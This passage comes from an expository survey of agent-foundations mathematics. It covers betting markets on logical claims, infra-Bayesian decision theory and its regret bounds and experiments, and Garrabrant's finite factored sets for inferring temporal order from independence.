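Some later work uses markets of programs to make decisions. Caspar Oesterheld's work on bounded inductive rationality, for example, includes decision problems and games whose rewards depend on logical questions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a calculation can answer all the logical questions in these examples by a fixed time, because the games have to give out their rewards. This restriction makes such a market easier to run than one that prices every sentence of arithmetic, but it excludes many general claims about what a program will ever do.

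Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want to bet on claims that are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so a share in it can pay \$1 when he does. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a share in it can pay \$1 at once, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But the claim that at least one of infinitely many versions of a program never crashes, on any input, is neither. No amount of testing can confirm that a version never crashes, and refuting the claim would require finding a crash in every version.

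Checking the first $t$ versions on the first $t$ inputs, for larger and larger $t$, doesn't solve the problem. For example, the claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but for every $t$ it is true of the numbers up to $t$. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can always approach the truth if the market includes claims with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

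Their market instead sells the right to play a game. The holder of a share in "there is a version that never crashes" can exchange it for a share in a claim about a finite list of versions that the holder picks. The holder of a share in a "for every" claim must accept an exchange for a share in a claim about a finite list of cases that an opponent picks. The exchanges end with a claim that a calculation can check, and the share pays \$1 if that claim is true. In the example about numbers, if the holder names every number up to 1,000, the opponent replies with 1,001 and the share pays nothing.

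The price measures how much traders would pay to play, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. If a version that never crashes exists but nobody can find it, a share may be worth very little. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that their traders lack the usual incentive to bid up to their own probability. They relate the result to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires a way to produce it. This might be an advantage for a safety engineer, who can't use a safe version that nobody can identify.

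They also raise three objections to logical induction. It doesn't use the relationship between a general claim and its instances, it depends on a choice of axioms but gives no reason to believe them, and it is hard to extend beyond formal logic. The first objection is somewhat overstated. If the axioms include ordinary logic, the limiting price of "some number has this property" can't be lower than the price for any particular number. But it can be higher than the instances justify. For example, the claim that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction always keeps a positive price. The objection about axioms is stronger, because the deductive process decides which worlds are plausible and no trader can profit by doubting it.

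Levine's September 2026 survey still presents the 2016 criterion as an answer to logical uncertainty. The accompanying open problem is to find explicit bounds on the lengths of proofs; it does not address how quickly prices improve.

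## What can an agent guarantee when none of its hypotheses is true?

A logical inductor can be unsure about a calculation it has no time to finish, but all it does is set prices. An agent that acts also has to cope with parts of the world it can't describe at all. The standard Bayesian agent does this badly because its best guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that one of its hypotheses is true. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions will eventually match what happens if it gives the true environment any probability above zero. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that this guarantee covers only what happens under the policy the agent is following. The agent may stay wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

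### When the list leaves out the truth

Gelb gives the example of an agent that watches a coin. It assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes's rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, all the agent's hypotheses are false, but its forecast settles at one half, which is the best approximation they allow. The forecast does not settle if the flips come in blocks that double in length, starting with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads and 8 tails. After ten blocks the agent has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 67 per cent, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. After those flips it gives heads 67 per cent, and the next 2,048 are all tails. More data never helps, because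 each block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined.

An engineer could add doubling blocks to the agent's list of hypotheses, but she can't add everything. An agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has available. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whom Gelb quotes, says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". If the agent is part of the world it predicts, an exact hypothesis would have to contain an exact model of the agent as well as everything else. Gelb calls this problem *irreflexivity*. It also arises between two agents. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that would give him a perfect model of himself.

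A reader of Gelb's article objected that an agent may be able to identify the true hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose a machine takes a map of who knows whom and outputs either the size of the largest group who all know each other or the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate either number for big maps. But the learner can find out which one the machine outputs by submitting a map of 50 people who all know each other, because the answer will be 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that nobody could write down a list of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that also contained an exact description of the universe. This claim is very plausible but has not been proved.

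Gelb uses a betting game to show what a missing hypothesis can cost. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob can refuse to bet, or he can bet on his answer, winning \$1.10 if he is right and losing \$1 if he is wrong. He thinks he has an even chance whichever question he gets, so he values each bet at 5 cents. But there is a 3/4 chance that he would get at least one of the questions wrong, and Omega always asks him that one. On average he makes

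$$0.25\times 1.10-0.75\times 1=-0.475$$

dollars per bet. A Bayesian who gave some probability to "Omega asks what I will get wrong" would soon stop betting, so the fault lies in Bob's list of hypotheses and not in Bayes's rule.

Gelb's other player, Ingrid, assigns no probabilities to how Omega picks the question. She judges each option by its value under the worst possible way of picking. Betting then has a negative value and refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses. If Omega were choosing by tossing a coin, her caution would cost her 5 cents a round.

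### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built infra-Bayesianism, a general theory based on Ingrid's way of reasoning. They introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. Kosoy said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that its purpose was to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

The simplest infra-Bayesian belief is a *credal set*, a closed convex set $K$ of probability distributions. Convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which member is correct, so it assigns no probabilities to them and values a reward function $f$ by its worst case:

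$$\mathbb E_K[f]=\min_{\mu\in K}\mathbb E_\mu[f].$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People will usually pay less for a \$100 bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability explains this. If red has probability $p$, the bets on red and black are worth $100p$ and $100(1-p)$, which add up to \$100, so they can't both be worth less than \$50, the value of either bet on the known urn. But if someone believes only that the probability of red is between 40 and 60 per cent, and values each bet by its worst case, both bets on the unknown urn are worth \$40.

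Credal sets let an agent describe the part of the world it understands and leave the rest open. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of an endless sequence of digits in which every other digit is 0. The agent can learn this pattern and rely on it even if no computer could predict the remaining digits.

This weakens realizability but does not remove it. The agent's list no longer has to include an exact description of the world, but it must still include a true one. The agent has no guarantee if every description on the list is false, and only a useless one if the sole true description is "anything can happen".

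### Updating without abandoning the plan

It is harder to say how such an agent should learn. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which give the following rewards.

| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
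|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans to compare before the toss. Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Matching the coin earns 1 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent should plan to say "tails" however the coin lands.

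Suppose the coin lands heads. Plain conditioning applies Bayes's rule to each environment separately and keeps both, since both gave heads probability one half. Saying "heads" now earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

A slight change to the payoffs makes the agent abandon the plan outright. Suppose saying "heads" in REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 when the coin lands heads. Before the toss, always saying "tails" is still better, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3. But after the coin lands heads, an agent that uses plain conditioning prefers to say "heads", with a worst case of 0.1 against 0. Before the toss, this agent would therefore pay to stop itself from choosing freely afterwards.

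Plain conditioning goes wrong because it discards the reward that the agent stood to earn if the coin landed tails, which differed between the two environments. Infra-Bayesianism keeps a record of it. It replaces each distribution $\mu$ with an *affine measure*, or a-measure, written $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. Its value for a reward function $f$ is $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, which the agent again evaluates by the worst member. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

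$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\ b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)f]\big),$$

where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. The left-hand part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The offset grows by the expected reward from the branches that the observation has ruled out.

In the original example, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. Heads had a probability of one half, so both scales fall to 0.5. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails". This adds $0.5\times1=0.5$ to the offset for COPY and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ to the offset for REVERSE HEADS. The agent then compares its options:

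| After seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the same values the agent calculated before the toss, so it keeps to its plan. The last step rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. Here that means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5, which doesn't change the ranking.

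The scales matter when the environments assign the observation different probabilities. If one gave it 50 per cent and another 1 per cent, the new scales preserve this 50 to 1 ratio, which plain conditioning would lose. When each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent has ordinary probabilities over the hypotheses, the rule reduces to Bayes's rule.

A drawback of this rule is that the updated state depends on the utility function and on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, so it is not purely a belief about the world. The beliefs of McGregor and colleagues' spy, who acts as if her first note has failed, depend on her goal in a similar way. An overseer who read an infra-Bayesian agent's offsets would learn about its plans and values as well as its expectations.

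### Why assume the worst?

Kosoy defends the worst-case rule because it provides guarantees. If the true environment fits one of the agent's descriptions, the agent will earn at least the worst-case value for that description. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee.

An infra-Bayesian agent need not let possible disasters dictate its choices, because it can also use ordinary probabilities. Suppose a meteor might strike tomorrow. Going to work is worth 1 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while phoning your parents to say goodbye is worth 0.5 if it misses and 0.1 if it hits. With Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, you never go to work, because phoning has the better worst case. With a 5 per cent chance of a hit, you go to work, because that is worth 0.95 and phoning is worth 0.48.

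So the theory does not require an agent to be paranoid, but someone has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities. The mathematics does not determine this choice, and the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on it.

### Regret when nature can choose

In Kosoy's imprecise version of the *bandit problem*, each option, or arm, has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, which the agent doesn't know. On every round, nature can pick any distribution from that set, based on everything that has happened so far.

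Kosoy's example is a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema may depend on the weather, the films and the lights. Traffic on a third road is also steady on average. Each hypothesis specifies these two averages and leaves the split between beach and cinema open.

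Regret here compares the agent's total reward over $N$ rounds with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets from the start. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose expected regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C\right).$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome. $C$ is the range of possible rewards, $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the problem, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The average loss per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so it becomes about ten times smaller over a hundred times as many days. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, so there can be infinitely many settings for the lights.

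This theorem covers only hypotheses stated as exact linear equations, such as "there are 700 leisure trips a day on average", and not "there are at least 700". Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. This limitation matters because many things that engineers know about safety are inequalities.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allow any closed convex sets. For a finite class $\mathcal H$ of hypotheses and $T$ rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, two of their theorems combine to give

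$$\text{regret}\ \le\ 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\sqrt T\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The designer chooses $\delta$, a small probability of failure. The *decision-estimation coefficient* $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ measures how hard the problem is. It is roughly the most reward that the best compromise between earning reward and learning can lose in one round, when the observations can separate the remaining hypotheses only to within $\varepsilon$.

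In favourable problems this coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the leading term then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal H|}$. Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta=0.01$, increasing the number of hypotheses from a thousand to a million raises that term by only a quarter. The other two terms add up to about 670, or 0.07 per round.

The logarithm comes from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, so the forecasts must come to agree with any true hypothesis.

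The market also includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, and it actually gives 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimistic bettor would correct it.

Appel and Kosoy also prove that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below $T^c$ for any exponent $c < 1$. This lower bound doesn't exactly match their upper bound, but together the two determine which problems an agent can learn at a power-law rate, provided that it can make sufficiently accurate forecasts.

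The theory applies to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and nature picks each transition from a set of permitted ones. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, it gives a regret bound of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, assuming a limit on the total reward in an episode. The best earlier bound did not need this assumption, but it grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. However, the new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

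Low regret on every true hypothesis means that the agent's average reward approaches at least the highest level that any of them implies. For example, if "this arm yields at least 0.2" and "this arm yields at least 0.6" are both on the list and both true, the average reward approaches at least 0.6. In the version with states, the theorem assumes that every episode begins from the same state, so it does not cover mistakes that permanently damage the world.

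Neither regret theorem uses offsets or the infra-Bayesian update. Both use ordinary credal sets, and in the episodic case the agent picks a complete policy before each episode, so it never has to revise a plan halfway through. Infra-Bayesianism's most substantial guarantees therefore don't depend on its most distinctive definition.

### What older work already had

Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991) wrote books developing theories of belief based on sets of probabilities. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published planning methods for robust decision processes. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an equivalent of the update rule in 1993, though they described beliefs as rankings of actions rather than using a-measures. Kosoy also points out that choosing the best worst case has the same mathematical structure as a two-player zero-sum game.

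Other researchers have independently combined credal sets with learning theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) infers a credal set from several training sets and proves bounds on a trained model's errors, both with and without realizability. It addresses prediction from data, whereas Appel and Kosoy's agent must act while still learning which constraints hold. Earlier work on learning in robust decision processes mostly assumed that the agent could train in an accurate simulation and needed protection only against small departures from it. Appel and Kosoy dropped that assumption, which is probably their clearest advance on earlier work.

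### An agent that others can predict

Diffractor and Vanessa also wanted to handle environments that respond to an agent's policy and not just to its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one. In the version that Aryal and colleagues programmed, the transparent box contains \$1. The closed box contains \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

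Let the agent take only the closed box with probability $p$, and let the predictor have accuracy $\alpha$. The predictor reads the agent's policy and expects it to take one box with probability

$$k=p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

The agent gets an average of $10k$ from the closed box and $1-p$ from the transparent one. Its expected reward is therefore

$$10k+(1-p)=(20\alpha-11)\,p+11-10\alpha.$$

This increases with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above $11/20=0.55$ and decreases below it. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, always taking one box earns \$9 on average and always taking both earns \$2. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly switched at 0.55.

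This is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The agent started with the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. It also had no Knightian uncertainty, so any program that compared whole policies using the same table would have done equally well.

Diffractor and Vanessa handle predictors with the *Nirvana trick*. They replace the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction, and give the agent infinite reward if it ever acts against that prediction. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box then yields 10 if the fixed prediction is "one box" and infinity if it is "both". Taking both yields infinity if the prediction is "one box" and 1 if it is "both". Because the agent considers only the worst case for each action, it ignores the environments in which the predictor is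 mistaken. It takes one box, since the worst case is 10 for one box and 1 for both.

The version with infinite rewards fails for policies that choose at random. Another version instead gives the agent the maximum ordinary reward forever, but it covers fewer problems. According to a later note alongside Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, the trick follows naturally from a more elegant formulation of the mathematics, though it looks contrived.

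### A trap for the confident

Aryal and colleagues also tested learning. In their *trap bandit*, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was the 0.7 arm and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world was risky. They compared it with *greedy* Bayesian agents, which always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

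| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. Pulling that arm would yield 9.6 less on average than pulling the other. A median regret of 9.6 then means that the agent pulled the trapped arm once and learned to avoid it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling it until disaster struck, since 100 such pulls have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

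When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. That arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so an agent that sticks to it gets no evidence about which kind of world it is in and cannot discover its mistake.

The comparison depends on an extreme prior, which gives a risky world a probability of only 1 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent per pull, a Bayesian who has worked out which arm gives higher rewards will avoid that arm whenever she puts the probability of a risky world above 4 per cent. A prior of 10 per cent would probably have prevented most of the losses. So the experiment shows that Knightian uncertainty protects an agent whose designers are confidently wrong about a danger, but not that a reasonably cautious Bayesian would do worse.

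In a third experiment, one arm's chance of giving a reward could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents did worse, but the researchers had given them priors that put all the probability on one corner of the permitted range. The researchers note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

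Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and they leave open how to extend it to large sets of hypotheses or to neural networks. Its regret grows linearly with time, so it does not achieve the $\sqrt T$ rates of the 2025 theorems, which concern a different algorithm.

### An agent without a boundary

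Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda* for AI alignment. According to Gelb, the agenda aims partly to prove theorems about how an AI system will behave over time in an unknown environment. Gelb argues that realizability fails in the cases that matter most for safety, including when a system modifies itself, builds successors or deals with other agents as complex as itself.

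This is a good reason to want theorems that don't assume realizability, but those proved so far cover only a few of these cases. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot as an application, with nature's choices representing people who react unpredictably to the robot's past actions. Their bounds apply to an idealised version of that. Neither their work nor Kosoy's gives bounds for an agent that rewrites its own program, and in 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa described the applications to embedded agents and reflection as more speculative than the rest.

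The theorems also assume that the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations. They can therefore guarantee that a cleaning robot will earn its reward, but not that the reward matches what its owner wants.

Kosoy and Appel's most ambitious proposal is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, discussed in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The proposal removes the standard model's boundary between agent and world. A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the whole physical universe and about mathematics, and asks which computations the universe is running, including the agent's own program. The agent's utility depends on which computations run and what they produce.

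This leads to the monotonicity problem. The theory in its original form can represent only preferences for which running an additional computation never makes things worse. For example, one universe might contain a single contented simulated mind, while another contains that mind and a second one in agony. A physicalist agent can be indifferent between the two or prefer the second, but it can't prefer the first. Most people would prefer the first, so such an agent could not fully share their values.

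The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 don't extend to physicalist agents, because both assume separate sets of actions and observations. Physicalism was meant to avoid assuming that boundary.

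## Can an agent's variables be recovered when nobody supplies them?

Theories of agency often assume a list of variables as well as a boundary between agent and world. The apparent goal of Kenton and colleagues' thermometer depended on that list. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, wanted a theory that doesn't take the list as given. Researchers can sometimes use Pearl's methods to infer from statistics which of several variables came first, but Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that someone must already have divided the world into variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, starts with the wrong division, which may lead to mistakes in her later reasoning.

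An alternative is to start with a list of possible outcomes and consider every variable that can be defined on it. Each way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable, so four outcomes give 15 variables. But many of these variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such relationships badly.

### A mean that no graph can place

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, demonstrate the problem with three variables. $X$ is a list of quantities, $Y$ is their mean, and $Z$ is a noisy copy of the mean. For example, $X$ could be the temperatures in ten rooms, $Y$ the average temperature, and $Z$ the reading on a display that shows the average with a random error. Two independences hold:

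- Given $Y$, the variables $X$ and $Z$ are independent. If you know the average, the separate temperatures don't help you predict the display.
- Given $X$, the variables $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. If you know all ten temperatures, you can calculate the average yourself, so hearing it tells you nothing new.

No causal graph has d-separations that match these facts. If $Z$ is d-separated from $X$ given $Y$, and from $Y$ given $X$, then $Z is also d-separated from both unconditionally. A graph with both d-separations would therefore make the display independent of the rooms.

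The natural graph, $X\to Y\to Z$, implies only independences that hold, but it doesn't imply the second one, because an arrow joins $Y$ directly to $Z$. This matters most when inferring the graph from data, because methods for doing so commonly assume that the independences in the data match the graph's d-separations exactly.

Any summary of a detailed description raises the same difficulty. An object's position in a photograph is a function of the pixels, and anything an engineer might call a neural network's belief is presumably a function of its units' activity. In their work on collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues dealt with this by putting the detailed and coarse descriptions in separate causal models and translating between them. Garrabrant and colleagues want both descriptions in the same model.

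### Outcomes as combinations of answers

A *partition* divides a set of outcomes into groups that don't overlap. It amounts to a question about the outcome, with one group for each answer. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the theory, Rohin Shah uses a menu of chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, Sprite and strawberry sorbet. "Drink, dessert or savoury?" divides the menu into three pairs, and "hot or cold?" into two groups of three. Together, the two answers always identify exactly one item. For example, the only hot dessert is lava cake.

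A *factorization* of a set is a collection of questions with this property, and each question is a *factor*. A finite set with a chosen factorization is a *finite factored set*. The questions "What is the first letter?" and "Hot or cold?" don't factorize the menu, because a hot item beginning with L could be lasagna or lava cake.

The 2024 paper presents the same structure as a *factored space*, a set of outcomes $\Omega=\Omega_1\times\dots\times\Omega_n$ with one component for each factor. A probability distribution *factorises* over this space if

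$$P(\omega)=\prod_i P(\omega_i),$$

which means that the factors are independent sources of randomness.

A cause and its effect can't both be factors, because they aren't independent. The causal chain fire → smoke → alarm becomes a factored space with five yes-or-no factors: whether there is a fire, whether there would be smoke with a fire, whether there would be smoke without one, whether the alarm would sound with smoke, and whether it would sound without smoke. This gives 32 outcomes. Smoke is then a variable determined by the first three factors.

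The *history* of a variable, $\mathcal H(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of fire contains one factor, that of smoke contains three, and that of the alarm contains all five. Garrabrant uses histories to define two relations:

$$X\perp Y\iff \mathcal H(X)\cap\mathcal H(Y)=\varnothing,\qquad X\le Y\iff \mathcal H(X)\subseteq\mathcal H(Y).$$

The relation on the left is *orthogonality*, which the 2024 paper renames *structural independence*. The relation on the right is Garrabrant's definition of time, and he reads it as "$X$ is before $Y$". If the history of $Y$ also contains something that the history of $X$ lacks, $X$ is strictly before $Y$. Fire is strictly before smoke, and smoke is strictly before the alarm.

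Time in this sense can differ from clock time. If someone rolls two dice at the same moment, their total still comes strictly after each die, because it depends on both. Shah compares the definition to physics, where everything that could have influenced a cause could also have influenced its effect. Garrabrant also proves that $X$ is before $Y$ exactly when every variable orthogonal to $Y$ is orthogonal to $X$. The order of events therefore follows from facts about independence, which makes it possible to infer the order from data.

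### The central theorem

New information can link factors that were separate. Suppose you toss two coins and learn only that they landed the same way up. You can now work out either coin from the other, so the history of the first coin includes both. The history of $X$ given an event $C$ is therefore the smallest set of factors $J$ such that $J$ determines $X$ within $C$, and $C$ links no factor in $J$ to a factor outside it. $X$ and $Y$ are structurally independent given $Z$ if their histories given $Z=z$ share no factor, for every value $z$.

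This definition works for the ten rooms, with the ten temperatures and the display error as the factors. Given the average, the list depends only on the temperatures and the reading depends only on the error, so $X$ and $Z$ are structurally independent. Given the list, the average is constant, so its history is empty and $Y$ and $Z$ are also structurally independent.

The central theorem connects histories, whose definition doesn't mention probability, to statistics:

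$$X\perp Y\mid Z\iff X\text{ and }Y\text{ are independent given }Z\text{ in every }P\text{ that factorises over }\Omega.$$

It is easy to show that disjoint histories imply independence. The other direction is much harder, and Garrabrant's original proof treats probabilities as polynomials. The probability of any event is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If independence holds for every distribution that factorises, the two sides of

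$$P(x,z)\,P(y,z)=P(x,y,z)\,P(z)$$

are the same polynomial. Polynomials split uniquely into irreducible ones, just as whole numbers split into primes. Each irreducible piece of $P(z)$ belongs to a group of factors that the condition $z$ links together. Such a piece divides the product on the left, so it must divide $P(x,z)$ or $P(y,z)$. Garrabrant deduces that each group is irrelevant either to $X$ or to $Y$, which means that their histories can't overlap.

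The corresponding theorem for causal graphs, which uses d-separation instead of structural independence, follows from this one once the graph is converted into a factored space, as with the fire alarm. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are structurally independent in the space, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it in the space. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) observes that d-separation and ancestry together determine a causal graph, so the conversion preserves all of the graph's structure. The new theorem also covers variables that aren't nodes, such as the sum of two nodes.

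The theorem requires independence in every distribution because a single distribution can produce independence by coincidence. For example, whether two fair coins match is independent of how the first one landed, although it depends on both coins. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the coins match 51 per cent of the time when the first is heads and 49 per cent when it is tails. The 2024 paper proves that if an independence holds under every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities, it is structural. Someone with data from only one distribution has to assume that the independences in it are not coincidental. People who infer causal graphs usually make a similar assumption.

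### Which bit came first?

Garrabrant's simplest inference uses two bits, $X$ and $Y$. Suppose one was sent over a noisy line and the other was received. An observer knows only how often each pair of values occurs, not which bit was sent.

| $X$ | $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 |

The bits usually agree, so they are dependent. As with the records of flu and fever, a causal graph with only these two variables can't show which came first. But the observer can define a third variable, $V$, for whether the bits differ. They differ 10 per cent of the time whether $X$ is 0 or 1, so $V$ is independent of $X$. It isn't independent of $Y$, because the bits differ 14 per cent of the time when $Y$ is 0 and 7 per cent when $Y$ is 1.

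If the independence of $X$ and $V$ isn't a coincidence, their histories don't overlap. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Anyone who knows $Y$ and $V$ can calculate $X$, so every factor in the history of $X$ is in the history of $Y$ or of $V$. None is in the history of $V$, so all of them are in the history of $Y$.
2. Anyone who knows $X$ and $Y$ can calculate $V$, so by the same reasoning the whole history of $V$ is in the history of $Y$.
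3. $V$ varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of $Y$ but not in that of $X$.

So $X$, the bit that someone sent, is strictly before $Y$ in every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors.

If $Y$ came first, 58 per cent of its values would have to be 1, and the line would have to change 6.9 per cent of the 1s and 14.3 per cent of the 0s. This is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence for those rates to make the errors independent of $X$.

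The proof doesn't use the dependence between $X$ and $Y$, but that dependence rules out a troublesome case. If the line changed exactly half the bits, $X$ would be independent of both $Y$ and $V$. If both independences were structural, $X$'s history would be empty, which is impossible for a bit that varies, so at least one must be a coincidence. When all four pairs are equally likely, any two of the three variables are independent, and the method can't determine which independences are structural. Garrabrant had hoped to use logical inductors' probabilities to work out which mathematical facts depend on which others. He expects this case to come up often in that setting, so he considers it a major obstacle.

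Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already published a method in 2017 for inferring causes from independences that involve functions of variables, but it covered only two yes-or-no variables. Factored sets allow any finite number of variables with finitely many values.

The two-bit argument also identifies which variables are basic. In the table, "what is $X$?" and "do the bits differ?" are more primitive than "what is $Y$?", which depends on both. Garrabrant relates this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about strange concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. People find colour and number more natural than bleen. If colour and number are independent and bleen isn't independent of them, factored sets give a formal reason for this preference.

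This is progress in explaining where variables come from, but someone must still supply the list of outcomes. For example, only an observer who can distinguish 01 from 10 could have written the table.

### Where the method stops

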